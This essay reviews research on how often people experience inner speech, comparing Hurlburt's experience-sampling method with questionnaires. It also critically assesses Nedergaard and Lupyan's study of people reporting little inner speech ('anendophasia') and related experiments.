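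More samples give a firmer answer about one person. If her true rate is *p*, the chance of no inner speech in *n* samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a one-sided 95% bound, the highest rate reasonably compatible with a score of zero. For ten samples the bound is about 26%, which is also the average for the whole group. For 35 samples, or roughly six days with the beeper, it is about 8%, which would still allow an hour and a quarter of inner speech in a 16-hour day. Lowering the bound to 3% would take about 100 samples.

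### The case of Lena

Lena, a student at Hurlburt's university, read Ryan Langdon's blog post in 2020 and recognised herself in it, because she believed that a voice constantly narrated her life. In February she contacted Hurlburt, who suggested studying her experience in public. He and Alek Krumm would announce the study beforehand, film every interview and post the uncut videos online as they went, whatever the outcome. They compared this to pre-registration, in which researchers publish their plans before collecting data so that they cannot quietly drop an unwelcome result.

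On her first sampling day, Lena reported her internal monologue in both of the samples she discussed with the interviewers. When they asked for details, she could not recall any of the words. Over the next ten days she reported no monologue. Of the 37 samples from those days, seven included words that she inwardly spoke or heard, all while she was reading or typing. Twenty included images, which surprised her because she had not thought of herself as a visual person. For example, while reading that older people tend to wake earlier, she inwardly saw a white-haired man watering his garden in the early morning light.

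By the fourth day Lena was revising her view of herself. She said she still felt she had words a lot, but was "also realizing I'm very visual".

Krumm and Hurlburt consider three explanations for the change after the first day. Lena's experience might have changed, the interviewers might have discouraged her from reporting a monologue, or she might have been wrong about it to begin with. They favour the last explanation. They had told her they wanted to hear about any monologue, which anyone can check in the videos.

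Counting the two discarded samples, the only ones with a monologue, would make little difference, since they would be two out of 39. The 37 later samples are compatible with a monologue in up to about 8% of Lena's waking moments, but are much harder to reconcile with one that never stops. She may therefore have been right that she had a monologue and wrong only about how often.

### Objections to the method

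The videos show what the interviewers said to Lena, but not what she would have told someone else. Hurlburt began the study convinced that people often misjudge their own experience. A participant might learn over repeated interviews which answers satisfy him, and Krumm and Hurlburt concede that more interviews create more opportunities for influence.

Asking for exact words could also bias the results. A participant who forgets the words of a silent sentence within a second or two may decide, after this happens several times, that there were no words. Hurlburt's interviewers recognise this possibility in the dinner example and ask the participant to note the words next time, but that helps only if she can do so before she forgets them.

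Hurlburt's main reply to the charge of influence is that the procedure guards against it. The opening question suggests no answer, the beeper sounds at random moments, and interviewers with different views can work together so that one notices what another takes for granted. Fayth's results also support him, because the training did not weaken her belief in her inner speech.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts, more generally, whether people can reliably describe their own experience at all. He and Hurlburt debated this in a 2007 book, *Describing Inner Experience?*, using samples of experience from a woman called Melanie. According to Hurlburt and colleagues, Schwitzgebel discussed the worry that repeated training could push participants into a set pattern of answers, and Hurlburt argued that DES could avoid this. The two agreed that no known method of introspection disturbs experience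 less than DES.

Schwitzgebel's doubt would weaken the case for the identity claim as well as the evidence against it, because Carruthers's 1996 argument for the claim also relied on how thinking seems to the thinker.

Replication is another difficulty. Krumm and Hurlburt expect other investigators to confirm easily that Lena had little inner speech, but they accept that another team might not find the experience she called "sensing". She used the word 69 times over nine days before they thought they understood it. They came to believe that she was having a thought while also being aware of a separate, empathic feeling. Agreement between interviewers, which Hurlburt and Heavey studied in 2002, would not show that a participant was right, since the interviewers might share the same expectations.

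Much of the published work comes from Hurlburt's own group, and Hurlburt and colleagues say they have little data from other cultures. They also tell readers to consider the interviewers' skill when judging a DES result. This is sensible advice, but it makes a failed replication hard to interpret, because Hurlburt could always blame the other team's interviewing.

Alain Morin, a psychologist who has long studied inner speech with questionnaires, told Jaekl that DES is "probably the best method we have", short of a device that records experience from the brain. Lapping-Carr and Heavey cite brain scans that they think support DES reports of inner speaking. On the simple question of whether people were saying words to themselves at a given moment, their trained reports about the last second seem better evidence than their general beliefs about themselves.

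### Moments of reasoning

Even perfectly accurate reports would not settle the identity claim, because the beeper samples all of waking life, including time spent driving or watching television. Suppose someone reasons in 10% of her waking moments and has inner speech in 25%. All of her reasoning could occur during inner speech, in which case she always reasons in words, or none of it could, in which case she never does.

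The overall rate of inner speech is informative only when inner speech is rarer than reasoning. If a person reasoned in 10% of moments and had inner speech in at most 8%, at least a fifth of her reasoning would have to occur without inner speech. If she reasoned in only 5% of moments, inner speech in 8% could accompany all of her reasoning.

DES studies do not supply the missing figure. Hurlburt treats reasoning as a mental process that may or may not appear in experience, and his interviewers describe only what appears. Ten samples per participant would also catch little reasoning. If people reasoned 10% of the time, about a third of participants would not be reasoning at any of their ten beeps.

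Researchers could test the identity claim more directly by beeping people while they work on problems that take several steps, such as the shopper's sum at the checkout. They could then compare each person's inner speech during reasoning with her inner speech at other times. Someone with no words in 35 such samples would have inner speech in at most about 8% of her reasoning moments, which would be hard to reconcile with the claim. But the samples would be less natural. Hurlburt is wary of experiments that tell people to talk silently, and setting them problems might also change how they think.

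A beep also samples only one instant of reasoning, which takes time. In Frankish's example of the woman deciding about a party, a beep might sound just after she silently asks "What will it be like?", while she is remembering Henry. Her report would contain no words, although one silent sentence had just prompted the memory and another was about to follow. To detect those sentences, interviewers would need to ask about the steps before and after the beep, which would mean relying more on memory, something DES is designed to avoid. Alternatively, they could collect reports from many beeps at different points in similar problems.

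Hurlburt's list of selected DES papers, updated in August 2026, includes studies of people reading and playing golf, so researchers have used the method to study specific activities. None of the titles mentions a reasoning task.

A few ordinary samples come close to showing step-by-step reasoning without words. In one, from her last day of sampling, Lena was on the phone to her brother, paying little attention to him, and pondering how injury and disease affect consciousness. Krumm and Hurlburt describe this as analytical thinking without explicit words or images. The identity claim has trouble explaining such moments, but their description does not include a series of steps, each depending on the one before.

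## Why questionnaires report far more inner speech than sampling

DES takes several days and many hours of interviewing, so researchers who want to study large groups usually rely on questionnaires, which take only a few minutes. On questionnaires, people tend to estimate that they experience inner speech about two-thirds of the time, whereas trained DES participants report it at about a quarter of beeps.

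### What the questionnaires measure

Most questionnaires about inner speech do not measure how much of the time a person has it. In the Internal Representations Questionnaire, which Lupyan developed with Hettie Roebuck, people rate how far they agree with statements about how they usually think, some about inner speech and others about visual images. Someone with a high verbal score regards words as typical of her thinking, but the score cannot be converted into the share of her day in which she has inner speech.

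The Varieties of Inner Speech Questionnaire, which draws on Vygotsky, measures the forms that inner speech can take, such as hearing another person's voice. The item on other people's voices gives the example "when I have done something foolish I hear my mother's voice criticizing me". Heavey, Moynihan and colleagues (2019) object in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report* that nobody knows how often a respondent does something foolish. Someone who hears her mother's voice only twice a year could truthfully answer "certainly applies to me". The revised version has answers running from "never" to "all the time", but it still concerns what inner speech is like when it occurs.

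Thomas Brinthaupt's Self-Talk Scale does measure frequency, but only in particular situations. Respondents rate 16 completions of "I talk to myself when…", such as "I should have done something differently", on a five-point scale from "never" to "very often". Talking aloud counts as well as talking silently. Some researchers convert the answers to a percentage by scoring each from 0 to 4 and dividing the total by the maximum of 64. Someone who answers "sometimes" throughout scores 50%, whatever frequency she had in mind. Heavey and colleagues point out that "often" can also mean very different rates, since people often brush their teeth and hurricanes often reach the United States.

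To avoid these problems, Heavey, Hurlburt and colleagues wrote the Nevada Inner Experience Questionnaire. It has two items for each of the five common kinds of experience in DES. One inner speech item is "How frequently do you talk to yourself in your inner voice?", and respondents mark a point on a line between "Never" and "Always". For the other, they mark what portion of their inner experience is in inner speech, described as "thinking in words". The researchers score each mark from 0 to 100 and average the two scores.

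Heavey and colleagues gave this questionnaire and the Self-Talk Scale to 260 students. The average for inner speaking was 68.3% on the first and 67.2% on the second. These averages are not directly comparable, because the first is meant to be a share of all experience, while the second covers 16 situations and includes talking aloud. Individual students' scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The two inner speech items on the Nevada questionnaire, which should have measured the same thing, correlated at only 0.33.

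The students also gave high figures for almost everything else: 74% for feelings, 66% for mental images, 62% for attention to sensations and 38% for unsymbolized thinking. With inner speaking, these add up to 308%. The total can exceed 100% because more than one kind of experience can occur at once, but 308% would mean that the average student has about three of the five at any given moment. DES participants have each kind in roughly a quarter of samples, which averages a little over one at a time. Whatever raises the questionnaire scores is therefore not specific to inner speech.

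### Testing the same people both ways

Averages from separate groups might differ because the people differ. Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics*, compared the two methods directly in three studies. Questionnaires gave frequencies two to four times as high as DES did, and the researchers call the two sets of estimates "irreconcilably discrepant".

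That ratio does not show whether the two methods rank people in the same order. They would if questionnaires inflated everyone's inner speech to the same degree, but if DES is right, the error varies from person to person. Lena and Fayth both believed that they had a great deal of inner speech, yet it occurred in seven of Lena's 37 samples and in 17 of Fayth's 18.

A correlation between the two sets of scores would show how closely the orders match, but unreliable measures can hide a relation that exists. A measure is reliable to the extent that it ranks the same people consistently, and the correlation that researchers observe is

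observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Heavey and colleagues estimated the reliability of their two inner speech items at 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Self-Talk Scale is somewhat more reliable, with a correlation of 0.66 between scores three months apart. If a questionnaire had a reliability of 0.50 and DES had one of 0.80, even a perfect relation between the true scores would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.63, and an observed correlation of 0.3 would correspond to a true correlation of nearly 0.5.

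### Silent reading

When people are sampled in everyday life, they may be doing something different at each beep. Two research groups instead studied people who were all reading, and their results differ even more.

In their largest experiment, Moore and Schwitzgebel analyzed responses from 1,233 students and paid online workers, who read a poem, a dialogue or a piece of descriptive prose on their own computers. Between 30 and 90 seconds after the page loaded, they heard a beep and the text disappeared. They then reported whether they had experienced inner speech in the final split second before the beep. Of these participants, 59% said yes, as did 57% of the 547 people in a further experiment. After finishing the passage, participants in the larger experiment also rated how often they had experienced inner speech while reading it, from 1 ("never") to 7 ("always"). The average rating was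 4.6, about 60% of the way up the scale.

In *Pristine Inner Experience While Silent Reading*, Brouwers, Heavey and colleagues (2018) used DES and found that people inwardly spoke the text in only about 3% of samples. They chose 16 participants from the top and bottom quarters of 260 people on a self-talk questionnaire, so the participants did not all think of themselves as inwardly quiet. The participants first spent four days sampling their ordinary experience. They then read whole short stories by F. Scott Fitzgerald and Ernest Hemingway, with eight beeps, the first on the 24th page.

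The 59% and 3% figures, whose gap Hurlburt calls "shockingly huge" in *On Investigating Inner Experience*, measure different things. The 3% covers only speaking the words of the story, whereas Moore and Schwitzgebel's participants could say yes to any inner speech, and the examples they had seen included hearing the characters talk. About a quarter of the samples that Brouwers and colleagues collected included words of some kind, with readers focusing on a particular word in the text, silently responding to the story, or saying something unrelated. If an untrained reader would call most of these inner speech, it is fairer to compare 59% with a figure of at most 25%, though 59% is still more than twice as high.

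When a beep prompted Moore and Schwitzgebel's participants to report on a single moment, their reports were close to their general ratings. This also rules out one simple explanation of the discrepancy, that people are good at reporting a single moment and bad at generalising. A random beep alone therefore does not produce the low figures typical of DES. The remaining differences are the training, the interview and the conditions of reading.

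Hurlburt thinks all of these matter. He argues that after a minute or so, participants were probably still wondering what the experiment was about. When the beep came, they had to read a page of new instructions, and may have reported the voice they read them in. Researchers could check this by teaching participants beforehand to press one key for yes and another for no, so that they would have nothing new to read.

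He also thinks that untrained people use the term too loosely, since a report such as "I was saying to myself that that guy is a jerk" often turns out to describe wordless anger. Even a sample of 1,233 people wouldn't correct for this if most people make the same mistake, because a large sample only averages out random errors.

Moore and Schwitzgebel do not rule out that their participants reported more inner speech than they had. They looked for behavioural evidence that the reports were accurate and found very little. People who reported more inner speech were not detectably better at remembering which words in a poem rhymed. They also did not have detectably more trouble with lists of similar-sounding words, such as "mad", "man" and "map", which should be harder for anyone who relies on sound. Moore and Schwitzgebel stay neutral on whether the reports are wrong, or are right but the experience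 makes little difference to tasks like these.

The reports did follow the text to some extent, with slightly more inner speech for dialogue than for description. Accurate reporters would show this pattern, but so would people who assumed that dialogue ought to be heard. People were also consistent when rating their inner speech during reading in general, with a correlation of 0.87 between ratings at the start and end of a session. But those ratings were less than 15 minutes apart, and people can consistently report a false opinion about themselves.

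### Ryan Langdon's samples

Langdon, whose blog post had drawn ten million views by the end of February 2020, believed that his inner monologue was constant. After Lena's interviews, he went through the same procedure with Hurlburt and Krumm, who again posted the videos online. His samples contained little inner monologue.

If DES is right about Langdon and Lena, they show that a confident answer can be badly wrong. But they are a poor guide to how wrong most people are, because both took part on account of what they believed about their monologue, and anyone who claims to have inner speech all the time can err only by overestimating it. Before he sampled his own inner experience, Langdon had also recorded two conversations with Krumm and Hurlburt about inner experience and how to explore it, so he may have known more than most participants about what Hurlburt expected to find.

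A later case can support either side. Hurlburt's *Inner Experience of*, an online collection of these interviews, includes a man called Tristan, who volunteered because he had constant pain in his head and elsewhere. Most of his samples contained no pain. Hurlburt sees this as another example of someone misjudging his own experience. A sceptic could reply that if sampling can miss constant pain, it could also miss a constant monologue, perhaps because people leave out whatever has been in the background all day. Hurlburt would answer that DES covers only what the person was directly experiencing at the moment of the beep, which excludes a pain Tristan was not feeling just then.

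### Three explanations for the gap

Questionnaires may overestimate inner speech because of how people arrive at an answer. Lapping-Carr and Heavey argue that methods other than DES mix experience with faulty memories, people's beliefs about themselves and their ideas of what inner experience should be like. The wording can also inflate answers. Someone who silently talks to herself a hundred times a day might well mark a point near "Always", but if each remark lasts five seconds, they take up about eight minutes, less than 1% of a 16-hour day. Silent remarks may also be easier to recall than other experiences because they are already in words. And a person considering whether she talks to herself may ask herself the question in words, which gives her an immediate example.

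DES may equally underestimate inner speech. Participants often stop reporting it after the first day, perhaps because they learn that reporting it leads to questions they cannot answer. Hurlburt concedes that his colleagues may have influenced the readers in the short-story study and have no data showing that their precautions worked. Moore and Schwitzgebel add that the interviewers follow no set script, which makes the method hard to replicate and the interviewers' influence hard to measure.

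The head-to-head comparison has the same weakness. Hurlburt invented DES, he and several of his co-authors wrote the Nevada questionnaire, and he had argued for years that people misjudge their experience. They expected this result, though that doesn't make it wrong. DES studies also always have small samples, as Moore and Schwitzgebel note, because the method takes so much time. Hurlburt himself says replication by researchers unconnected with him would be an important step. One set of interviews in the online collection, with a woman called Mel May, compares his view of DES with that of an outsider, Julian Bass-Krueger. This helps somewhat, but an independent team would need to repeat the whole comparison.

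A third possibility is that both methods are right about different things. A woman who says that she talks things through in her head may be describing what she does when something matters to her, such as a quarrel or a decision. If such occasions take up little of her day, random beeps will rarely catch them. This could explain how someone could score high on a questionnaire about habits or types of inner speech but have a low DES rate. It is less convincing for the Nevada questionnaire, whose second item is about the portion of inner experience that is in inner speech. Someone who answers 70% but has inner speech in 25% of moments is wrong, unless she took "thinking in words" to include thoughts whose words she neither says nor hears.

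Much of the gap probably arises because questionnaires overestimate inner speech. Their figures are hard to believe even without DES, because they imply that most people have several kinds of experience at nearly every moment. Lena's first-day report also casts doubt on them, because she could not recall a single word of the monologue she reported. The DES figures could also be wrong, because they depend on training whose effect on the reports nobody has measured independently.

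### Choosing people who lack inner speech

The discrepancy matters most to researchers who want to study people without inner speech, because the two methods may pick out different people. Suppose a researcher tests 100 people both ways and takes the 20 with the least inner speech on each measure. She should expect only four people to be in both groups if the measures are unrelated, and six or seven if their correlation is 0.3.

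Questionnaires may also misidentify the people with the most inner speech. Langdon and Lena would have scored near the top of a questionnaire, so a researcher would have classed them as having abundant inner speech. With enough people like them in the high-scoring group, the two groups would differ much more in their beliefs about themselves than in their experience. An effect of inner speech on memory or reasoning could then look small or disappear. If the groups did perform differently, the cause might be something else associated with describing oneself as a verbal thinker. Hurlburt has raised a similar objection to research on anendophasia.

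Researchers could reduce the problem by using a questionnaire to find candidates and DES to check them. They would have to check the high scorers as well as the low ones, and they would still miss anyone who has no inner speech but believes she talks to herself all day. Checking would also take a lot of time. With six beeps a day and the first day discarded, 35 usable samples from one person take seven days and about seven hours of interviews. Ten people from each end of the scale would need about 140 hours of interviews.

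## Comparing people with much and little reported inner speech

The best-known comparison of people with much and little inner speech relied on a questionnaire alone to tell the two groups apart. Johanne Nedergaard, a linguist at the University of Copenhagen, and Gary Lupyan, a cognitive scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to know whether people who say they have little inner speech perform differently on tasks that seem to call for it.

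### Choosing the two groups

Nedergaard and Lupyan started with 1,037 students and paid online workers who had filled in the Internal Representations Questionnaire for other studies. Respondents rate each of the questionnaire's statements from one to five, according to Scientific American's *Not Everyone Has an Inner Voice Streaming through Their Head*. Nedergaard and Lupyan invited people whose average verbal score was at most 3.5 or at least 4.25. They excluded ten who had answered at random, missed an experiment or clearly ignored the instructions, which left 47 people with high scores and 46 with low ones. The two groups were similar in age, gender and education.

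The low scores were low only compared with other people's. The middle of the scale is 3, so someone who scores 3.5 leans towards agreeing with statements such as that she thinks about problems by holding a conversation with herself. Nedergaard and Lupyan acknowledge that many of the low scorers reported some inner speech. The experiments therefore compared people with more and less inner speech, and possibly every participant had some.

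With groups of this size, the study had about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.6 standard deviations (*d* = 0.6). If two groups differ by that much, the average member of the better group outperforms about 73% of the other group. The study was likely to miss much smaller differences.

### Remembering words and judging rhymes

In the memory task, participants saw five written words one after another and then typed them in the same order. Each participant did this 24 times, with eight lists from each of three sets. One set contained words that sound alike but mostly look different ("taut", "wart", "bought", "sort", "caught"), another contained words that look alike but sound different ("rough", "cough", "through", "dough", "bough"), and the control set contained words with little in common, such as "plea" and "friend".

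In the rhyming task, participants saw two pictures, such as a bone and a cone, and had five seconds to decide whether their names rhymed. There were no words on the screen, so participants had to think of both names and compare their sounds. Of the 60 pairs, 20 had rhyming names that were spelled alike, 20 had rhyming names that were spelled differently, such as "drawer" and "door", and 20 did not rhyme. Nedergaard and Lupyan later dropped five pairs, including "rake" and "cake", because at least half the time participants had judged that they did not rhyme, probably after giving one of the pictures a different name.

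| | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Control words recalled in the right place, out of 5 | 4.19 | 3.69 |
| Words that look alike | 3.72 | 3.52 |
| Words that sound alike | 3.43 | 3.02 |
| Correct on rhymes spelled alike | 92.0% | 84.5% |
| Correct on rhymes spelled differently | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Correct on pairs that do not rhyme | 98.5% | 95.6% |

People with less inner speech did worse on both tasks. They were also, on average, about a tenth of a second slower to judge rhymes, but this difference was not statistically reliable (*p* = 0.42, meaning that chance alone would produce a relation at least this strong 42% of the time). *Scientific American* nonetheless reported that people with more inner speech were faster.

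Nedergaard and Lupyan also predicted that the low scorers would have less trouble remembering lists of similar-sounding words. These lists are hard because people confuse the sounds, so relying less on sound should help. But the low scorers recalled 0.67 fewer words from these lists than from the control lists, and the high scorers recalled 0.76 fewer, so the groups did not reliably differ. The low scorers therefore seem to have remembered the words by their sound much as the high scorers did. They may have had inner speech during the task, or their brains may have stored the sounds without any experience of hearing them.

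The main results are moderately strong, with *p*-values of 0.011 for memory and 0.005 for rhyming accuracy. But Nedergaard and Lupyan ran about seven main tests across the four tasks, which raises the odds of a false positive. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving about 0.007. The rhyming result meets that threshold and the memory result does not. Nedergaard and Lupyan also did not preregister the study, so nobody can check which analyses they had planned. But both results follow from earlier theories about inner speech, and the data and code are public.

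The cause of the difference between the groups is less clear. Nedergaard and Lupyan mention that high scorers might be more conscientious or better at introspection, and reply that the low scorers did not do worse on everything. This is a good reply to the worry about carelessness, which should have produced mistakes in the other tasks too. But some people may be worse at perceiving the sounds of words, which could make them both worse at rhymes and less inclined to talk to themselves. Four of the low scorers, and none of the high scorers, had a first language other than English, which may have added a little to the gap.

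### Switching between sums and comparing silhouettes

The third task was simple arithmetic. In each block, participants saw 30 numbers and added 3 to each or subtracted 3 from each. In some blocks they had to alternate, so someone who saw 45, 83 and 22 and began by adding would answer 48, 80 and 25. In one of these blocks a plus or minus sign showed which operation came next, and in another a colour did. The hardest block had no cue, so participants had to remember which operation they had just done.

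Earlier experiments gave Nedergaard and Lupyan reason to expect a difference between the groups. Having to keep repeating a word aloud makes people worse at alternating between tasks without cues, but not with them. Many psychologists conclude that people normally remind themselves with silent words such as "add" and "subtract". Yet in the uncued block the high scorers were right 94.6% of the time and the low scorers 93.2%, and both took about 2.7 seconds per answer, with no reliable difference in accuracy or speed.

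The low scorers may have had other ways of keeping track of which operation to use. According to the University of Copenhagen's *People without an inner voice have poorer verbal memory* (2024), some participants tapped with the index finger for one operation and the middle finger for the other. The arithmetic was also so easy that nearly everyone did well, which left little room for a difference in accuracy.

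In the fourth task, participants saw two black silhouettes of cats or dogs. In the relevant trials, they had to say whether the two pictures were identical. They took 923 milliseconds on average to answer that two different cats, or two different dogs, were not identical, and 843 milliseconds for a cat and a dog. Lupyan had found this effect before, and one explanation is that the word "cat" comes to mind for both pictures and makes them seem more alike. If inner speech contributes to that, people with less of it should show a smaller delay. The delay was about the same at all levels of reported inner speech.

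### How large a difference the study could miss

These two results do not establish that inner speech makes no difference to switching tasks or comparing pictures, because the tests may have been too small to detect a difference between the groups.

With 47 people in one group and 46 in the other, the standard error of the difference between their mean scores is about √(1/47 + 1/46), or 0.21 standard deviations. Even if the two groups had scored the same, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to +0.4. A true difference of 0.3 standard deviations would be large enough to matter for a theory of inner speech, but a study of this size would detect it only about 30% of the time.

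The silhouette result is more precise, because each person made 200 judgments. Still, given the interval Nedergaard and Lupyan report, the 80-millisecond delay could be about 30 to 40 milliseconds longer for people one standard deviation above the average verbal score than for people one standard deviation below it.

To show that groups are equivalent, researchers must first decide the smallest difference that would matter, then collect enough data to show that the true difference is smaller. They would need about 190 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out differences larger than 0.3 standard deviations, assuming there is truly no difference. Groups of about 48 would be enough only to rule out differences larger than 0.6.

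People can also get equal scores by different methods. Nedergaard and Lupyan looked for signs of this by correlating performance across tasks. Among people who reported little inner speech, for example, those who remembered more words also tended to be better at judging rhymes with different spellings, with a correlation of 0.48. Such correlations were weaker among people who reported much inner speech, mostly between 0.16 and 0.30. Nedergaard and Lupyan suggest that people with less inner speech rely on some common mechanism across tasks. That is possible, but with groups this small, chance would produce a gap as wide as that between 0.48 and 0.16 about 9% of the time, and the 26 measures they compared make 325 pairs.

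### Talking aloud as a substitute

After the experiments, participants said whether they had talked aloud during each task. In the memory task, 10 of the 47 high scorers and 13 of the 46 low scorers said they had. In the rhyming task, 23 high scorers and 21 low scorers said so. Among those who had talked aloud, the low scorers did about as well as the high scorers, and the gap appeared only among those who had worked in silence.

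The obvious explanation is that saying the words matters, and that saying them aloud works about as well as saying them silently. A low scorer who murmurs "bone, cone" hears the rhyme, as someone else might hear it in her mind. This fits the dependence claim, which does not require the words to be silent. It would be a problem for the view that inner speech can do something that talking aloud cannot.

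The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the overall differences. A comparison of 10 people with 13 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, so the absence of a gap among them is weak evidence by itself. Nedergaard and Lupyan's better argument is that reported inner speech was less closely related to performance among people who talked aloud than among people who did not. The *p*-values for this were between 0.025 and 0.031, and Nedergaard and Lupyan urge caution because the study had less power to detect such patterns. Participants also chose whether to talk, and those who did may have been trying harder or may have discovered that it helped them. An experiment that randomly assigned half the participants to talk aloud could rule this out.

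Even if the finding holds up, it would not show that reasoning is verbal, because both tasks were about words. Supporters of the communicative conception of language, who think that reasoning happens in some other medium, would readily agree that nobody can tell whether two names rhyme without retrieving the names in some form. In the arithmetic task, which had less to do with words, 20 high scorers and 13 low scorers said that they had talked aloud, but talking aloud made no obvious difference to how the groups compared.

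### A name for having no inner speech

Nedergaard and Lupyan had already suggested the term "anendophasia" in an earlier version of the work, *Not Everyone Has an Inner Voice*, presented at a conference in Sydney in July 2023. They built the word from Greek parts meaning "lack", "inner" and "speech", after consulting people who say they have no inner speech. They modelled it on "aphantasia", the name for a lack of visual imagery. "Aphantasia" gave researchers a common term to search for, and people who recognised themselves in it formed an online community with more than 60,000 members.

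Anthony Lambert, a psychologist at the University of Auckland, and a colleague had already proposed a related word, "anauralia", in 2021 for a lack of all imagined sound. Nedergaard and Lupyan think the word misses what is distinctive about inner speech. Many people who say they have no inner speech can imagine music, and inner speech can include a feeling of forming the words as well as a sound.

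Researchers argue that people who report little or no inner speech are not making it up, because their answers are consistent over time and are associated with measurable differences in performance. The experiments give this some support, since a questionnaire that measured only how people describe themselves would be unlikely to predict whether they notice that "drawer" rhymes with "door".

A low score does not necessarily mean that someone has no inner speech. Charles Fernyhough, a psychologist at Durham University who studies inner speech, told Scientific American that being in the bottom fifth on one scale is "by no means an absence of inner speech". He was also wary of the term "anendophasia", because people might take it for a medical condition. The University of Copenhagen's press release blurs the distinction between little inner speech and none. It describes the low scorers as "participants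 without an inner voice" and says that such people make up 5–10% of the population, a figure the experiments were not designed to estimate.

Andreas Lind of Lund University raised the same problem in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?* (2025), published in the same journal as the study. Lind calls the results an original contribution but says that Nedergaard and Lupyan drew an unfounded conclusion from them. Lind finds no compelling evidence that anyone lacks inner speech altogether, either in their experiments or in the earlier research and personal accounts they cite.

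Lind is right that the experiments could not show a complete absence of inner speech in people who mostly reported having some. Despite its title, *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* concludes only that some people *report* not experiencing one. Lind's criticism leaves open whether anyone lacks inner speech entirely, and it would be just as hard to show that everyone has at least a little.

Hurlburt replied to both sides in January 2026 in *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*. His argument depends on a distinction between two ways of checking a psychological claim. The usual way is to check validity, by showing that a measure relates to other things as the researchers' theory predicts. For example, a good test of anxiety should predict who avoids public speaking. The other way is to check fidelity, which is how faithfully a description matches the experience it describes.

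A measure can predict other scores well without describing people's experience accurately. Suppose a questionnaire on how much people enjoy crosswords predicted how many words they can remember. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether they hear a voice when they think. Hurlburt argues that Nedergaard and Lupyan treated anendophasia as a construct, something researchers infer from a pattern of scores, and then mistakenly drew conclusions about what people experience. In his view, only methods that aim for fidelity to experience, such as Descriptive Experience Sampling (DES), can show whether someone has inner speech.

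Hurlburt nevertheless disagrees with Lind about whether there are people with little or no inner speech. He distinguishes people who are completely anendophasic from those who are mostly so, and suggests that at least the second kind exist and are probably common. He adds that it may be impossible in practice to tell the two apart. Even 300 samples without inner speech, which would take 50 days to collect, could not rule out that a person has nearly ten minutes of it a day.

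His suggestion that such people are common is less well supported. The main evidence is the 2008 study of 30 students, five of whom reported no inner speaking. Chance may account for one or two of those five, and any of them might have heard words inwardly. There is also no independent record of the experience to compare with DES reports, so skeptics of the method will doubt that the reports are accurate.

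Nedergaard and Lupyan do not appear to have published a formal reply. The programme of Pompeu Fabra University's *Inner Speech in Action Final Workshop* (2026), held in Barcelona in June, includes a summary of a talk by Nedergaard on the evidence for anendophasia. She argues that researchers have good reason to take people's reports seriously, but she leaves open whether having very little inner speech is continuous with having none, and how anendophasia affects problem-solving. She concedes part of Lind's point by treating the first question as open. Lupyan told Scientific American in 2024 that they hoped to test people with extremely low scores.

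### Related experiments

No direct replication of the four experiments seems to have appeared by late 2026. Other researchers have tested similar people on similar tasks, with mixed results.

Lambert's group in Auckland found no sign of poorer memory. Schelp, Quigley-Tump and colleagues (2023) compared six people who reported no auditory imagery with 30 others on tests of memory for words. The two groups did about equally well and had about the same amount of trouble with similar-sounding words. The six may have paid more attention to meaning, since they made mistakes such as recalling "taxi" instead of "cab". With only six such people, the study could have missed a difference of the size that Nedergaard and Lupyan found. Both studies found that people who report a silent mind still confuse words that sound alike.

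These participants were probably also more unusual than Nedergaard and Lupyan's low scorers. Lambert (2023), in *Anauralia*, estimates that just under 1% of people in New Zealand have no auditory imagery. A person can lack imagined sound and still have some experience of words, so the two groups may not lie on the same scale. If they do, and less inner speech means worse memory, people at this extreme should do worst of all. Pounder, Eardley and colleagues (2024), in *No clear evidence of a difference between individuals who self-report an absence*, also compared people who report no auditory imagery with typical imagers, this time on tasks meant to require such imagery, and again found no clear difference.

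In *Resistance to Articulatory Interference in Auditory Verbal Aphantasia*, Pesci, Chauvin and colleagues tested 53 people, ten of whom reported that they could not hear an inner voice. Everyone judged whether words rhymed while occupying their speech system, and again while tapping a foot. Occupying the speech system reduced accuracy more in people with typical auditory imagery than in the others. Pesci and colleagues conclude that people can compare the sounds of words without imagining saying them. They describe the study as preliminary and are repeating it with more people.

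The silhouette result may also have an exception. *Interindividual Differences in Higher and Lower-Order Object-Related Cognition* (2024) reports a study in which people completed a German version of the same questionnaire and matched words to pictures. Those with higher verbal scores were faster overall but were slowed more when the items had similar meanings. The researchers take this to mean that people who rely more on language sort objects into sharper categories. This task included words and the silhouette task did not, which may explain why only this one showed a detectable effect of inner speech.

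### An experiment on reasoning

None of Nedergaard and Lupyan's tasks required participants to use one conclusion to reach another, as a shopper does when she uses her total to work out her change. The arithmetic task came closest, because participants had to remember whether they had just added or subtracted to know which to do next. But each answer was 3 more or 3 less than the number on the screen and didn't depend on the previous answer.

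The study therefore bears on reasoning only indirectly, through memory. If Munroe is right about mental arithmetic, someone who remembers words less well might struggle with long calculations. But the low scorers' disadvantage was modest. They could still recall between three and four words in order, and the shopper has to remember only one total.

A direct test would need problems in which each step uses the result of the previous one. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language* describes three reasoning tests that a brain-imaging team has used: finding the rule that turns one list of numbers into another, judging whether a conclusion follows from two premises, and picking the odd one out from a grid of geometric patterns. The second would be a poor choice because its premises are sentences. A participant without inner speech could use the words on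 the screen, and a defender of the dependence claim could then say that the participant had reasoned in language.

Shapes or patterns avoid this difficulty. Participants might learn that each symbol changes a shape in a particular way, such as by turning it or filling it in, and then work out what a shape becomes after one, three or five symbols in a row. Varying the number of steps would help separate trouble linking steps from trouble with the steps themselves. Someone who gets 95% of single steps right should solve about 77% of five-step problems (0.95⁵) if errors at different steps are independent. If she solves far fewer, she probably has difficulty carrying results forward.

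The experimenter would also have to control talking and writing, which participants in the 2024 study were free to do. Each person could solve some problems in silence without paper, some while talking aloud, and some while making notes, in a random order. A microphone would pick up muttering, and sensors on the lips and throat might detect smaller movements. A beep would sound during some of the problems, and interviewers would ask what the person was experiencing as she worked.

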